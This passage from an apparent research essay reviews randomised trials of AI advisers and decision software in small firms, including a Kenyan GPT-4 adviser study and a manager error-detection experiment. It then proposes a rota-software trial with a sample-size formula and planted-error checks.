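In the most informative study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls and poultry farms. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The adviser's average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained about 15%, although the evidence for the gain is weaker.

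The study's explanation for this split changed between versions. The 2024 draft suggested that the weaker performers asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and that the difference seemed to come from which advice the owners chose to follow.

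If that is right, the owners' judgement determined whether the AI helped or harmed their businesses, which makes the trial relevant to oversight. But the researchers didn't vary how owners judged the advice. Everyone with the adviser got the same warning that it could be wrong, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, so more experienced users might choose better.

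Other randomised studies also did not vary oversight. In *Mapping AI into Production*, some of 515 high-growth startups received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that received it found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trials Database* lists a study of small eBay sellers that randomised the introduction of a dashboard with sales data. The aluminium wholesaler's pricing experiment varied only whether salespeople saw the software's price.

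Several further trials have registered their plans:

- Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, describes a British trial with 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms. All of them attend a workshop, and some also get a year's access to AI tools, with or without free consulting.
- Cirera and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plan to give 600 unregistered firms an AI assistant, business software, both or neither.
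- Choi and Liu (2025), in *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, compare teams of founders with unlimited and limited access to AI agents during a short event where they create software.
- Karim (2026), in *Why Don't Small Firms Adopt Analytics?*, plans to send about 300 independent shop owners in the rural American South advice based on their own sales data. The advice arrives as a weekly summary, as prompts timed to decisions such as staffing, or as prompts with personal support. A fourth group has to wait until the end of the trial.

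Karim's trial, which was due to start in November 2026, comes closest to testing how an owner works with software. It will measure whether owners match staffing to their busy hours, but not how many of the software's mistakes they find.

The experiment by Wiles and colleagues measured how well managers caught errors in documents, and varied the description of who had drafted them. Some managers were told it was an AI tool, others an "AI employee" or a human employee. The draft paper found that, on average, describing the AI as an employee did not reduce error detection. The catch rate fell only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, by about seven percentage points from 37%. Large firms were more likely to have such charts, so the finding may not apply to a small firm such as a café. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* summarises the results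 more broadly, as showing that treating AI as an employee lowers the quality of review.

### Do results from large chains carry over?

An owner can't assume that overrides will affect profits in her firm as they did at a large retailer. The two businesses differ in at least four ways, some of which make overrides more profitable and others less. The direction of each effect is easier to judge than its size, which nobody seems to have measured.

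A small firm has less data, so its forecasts are probably worse and the owner's knowledge more useful. In the car-parts experiments, people helped most with products that had little sales history, and nearly everything a nine-person café sells has little history by a chain's standards. But with fewer results, the owner also has less chance to learn when her hunches are wrong.

In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) introduced a basic ordering system in some shops of a convenience-store chain and compared them with the rest. Product availability improved by 2.9%, and managers spent 36.5% less time on daily orders. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger amounts than the system recommended, because they expected demand that it hadn't yet detected. The researchers conclude that a simple forecast can work in a small shop if the manager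 is free to change it. That is plausible, but they didn't test what happens when managers can't override the system.

The café owner also knows her staff better than a chain's head office does, so her changes to who works with whom should be more valuable than a chain's results suggest. But knowing them well can also make favouritism and grudges more likely, so her changes to who gets the good shifts may be worse.

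Small firms are more likely to use the vendor's standard settings because they have no analyst to adjust them. Those settings can cause errors, for example by assuming that every boiler service takes 45 minutes. The first few checks should therefore find more errors than they would at a chain that corrected its settings years ago. The difference shrinks once the owner has fixed the settings.

On the other hand, the café has no second reviewer. A routine that catches the same share of errors would therefore leave more of them uncorrected there than at a chain where head office checks again, and a bad reviewer would do more damage.

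These differences suggest that a well-informed owner gains more from intervening than a chain's manager does, but that results vary more from one small firm to the next. The Kenyan trial is consistent with this, since the same AI adviser seemed to help some owners and harm others.

### A trial that a software supplier could run

A supplier of rota software could test a review routine on its own clients. Suppose it recruits firms with fewer than 50 employees and about 40 shifts or jobs a week, counts their errors for four weeks, and then randomly divides the firms into two groups. One group carries on as before, and the other uses the five-minute weekly review for 12 weeks. In both groups, a person still decides on dismissals, large cuts in hours and dangerous work.

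The main measure would be the number of errors that reach staff or customers each week. Researchers who don't know which group a firm is in could count them by comparing the published rotas with clock-in records and a short weekly text survey of staff. Managers can't do this themselves, because those with the new routine may notice and report more errors. The researchers would also record wrong overrides, how long errors went uncorrected and the hours spent on review.

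Comparing different firms takes more data than comparing the same firms before and after, because some firms make more errors than others anyway. A standard formula allows for this:

firms per group = 1 + 7.85 × [(a + b) ÷ w + k² × (a² + b²)] ÷ (a − b)²

Here a is the number of weekly errors per firm without the routine, b is the number with it, w is the number of weeks, and k is the standard deviation of the firms' underlying error rates divided by their average. To detect a fall from 1.2 to 0.8 weekly errors over 12 weeks, the trial needs about 35 firms per group if k is 0.5, but about 110 if k is 1. Nobody seems to know k for small firms, so the supplier should recruit about 120 per group. The researchers could use the counts from the first four weeks to correct for some of the differences between firms.

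The trial could also use planted errors to get a second result from the same firms. If, at the end, every manager checks one or more practice rotas containing 20 planted errors in total, the trial could detect a difference of about seven percentage points between the two groups' catch rates. This assumes that managers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Managers will probably concentrate harder on a practice rota than on a real one, but this should affect both groups.

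The supplier should put all branches with the same owner in the same group, as Karim does, so that the owner doesn't introduce the new routine in comparison branches. Competing firms can also affect each other's results. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) examines this problem in an Airbnb test of a change to the prices it suggests to hosts. A host who lowers a price may take guests from a neighbour in the comparison group, so the effect looks bigger than it is. Assigning each cluster of listings to a single group reduced the bias. Competition affects sales more than rota errors, so if the trial also measures revenue, the supplier should put all firms in the same town in the same group.

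Independent researchers should publish the plan before the trial starts and analyse the results, so that the supplier can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI use, covering topics such as transparency and repeatability. If the new routine works, the comparison group should get it when the trial ends.

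The trial wouldn't take much of the firms' time. Each of 120 managers would spend 90 minutes on it, half an hour in training and an hour on 12 five-minute reviews. If all 240 managers also spend 40 minutes on the practice test, the total is 340 hours, or about £12,000 at the ICO's rate. The researchers and the supplier's programmers would cost extra. If the routine were no better than what managers already do, each client could drop it and save about an hour every three months.
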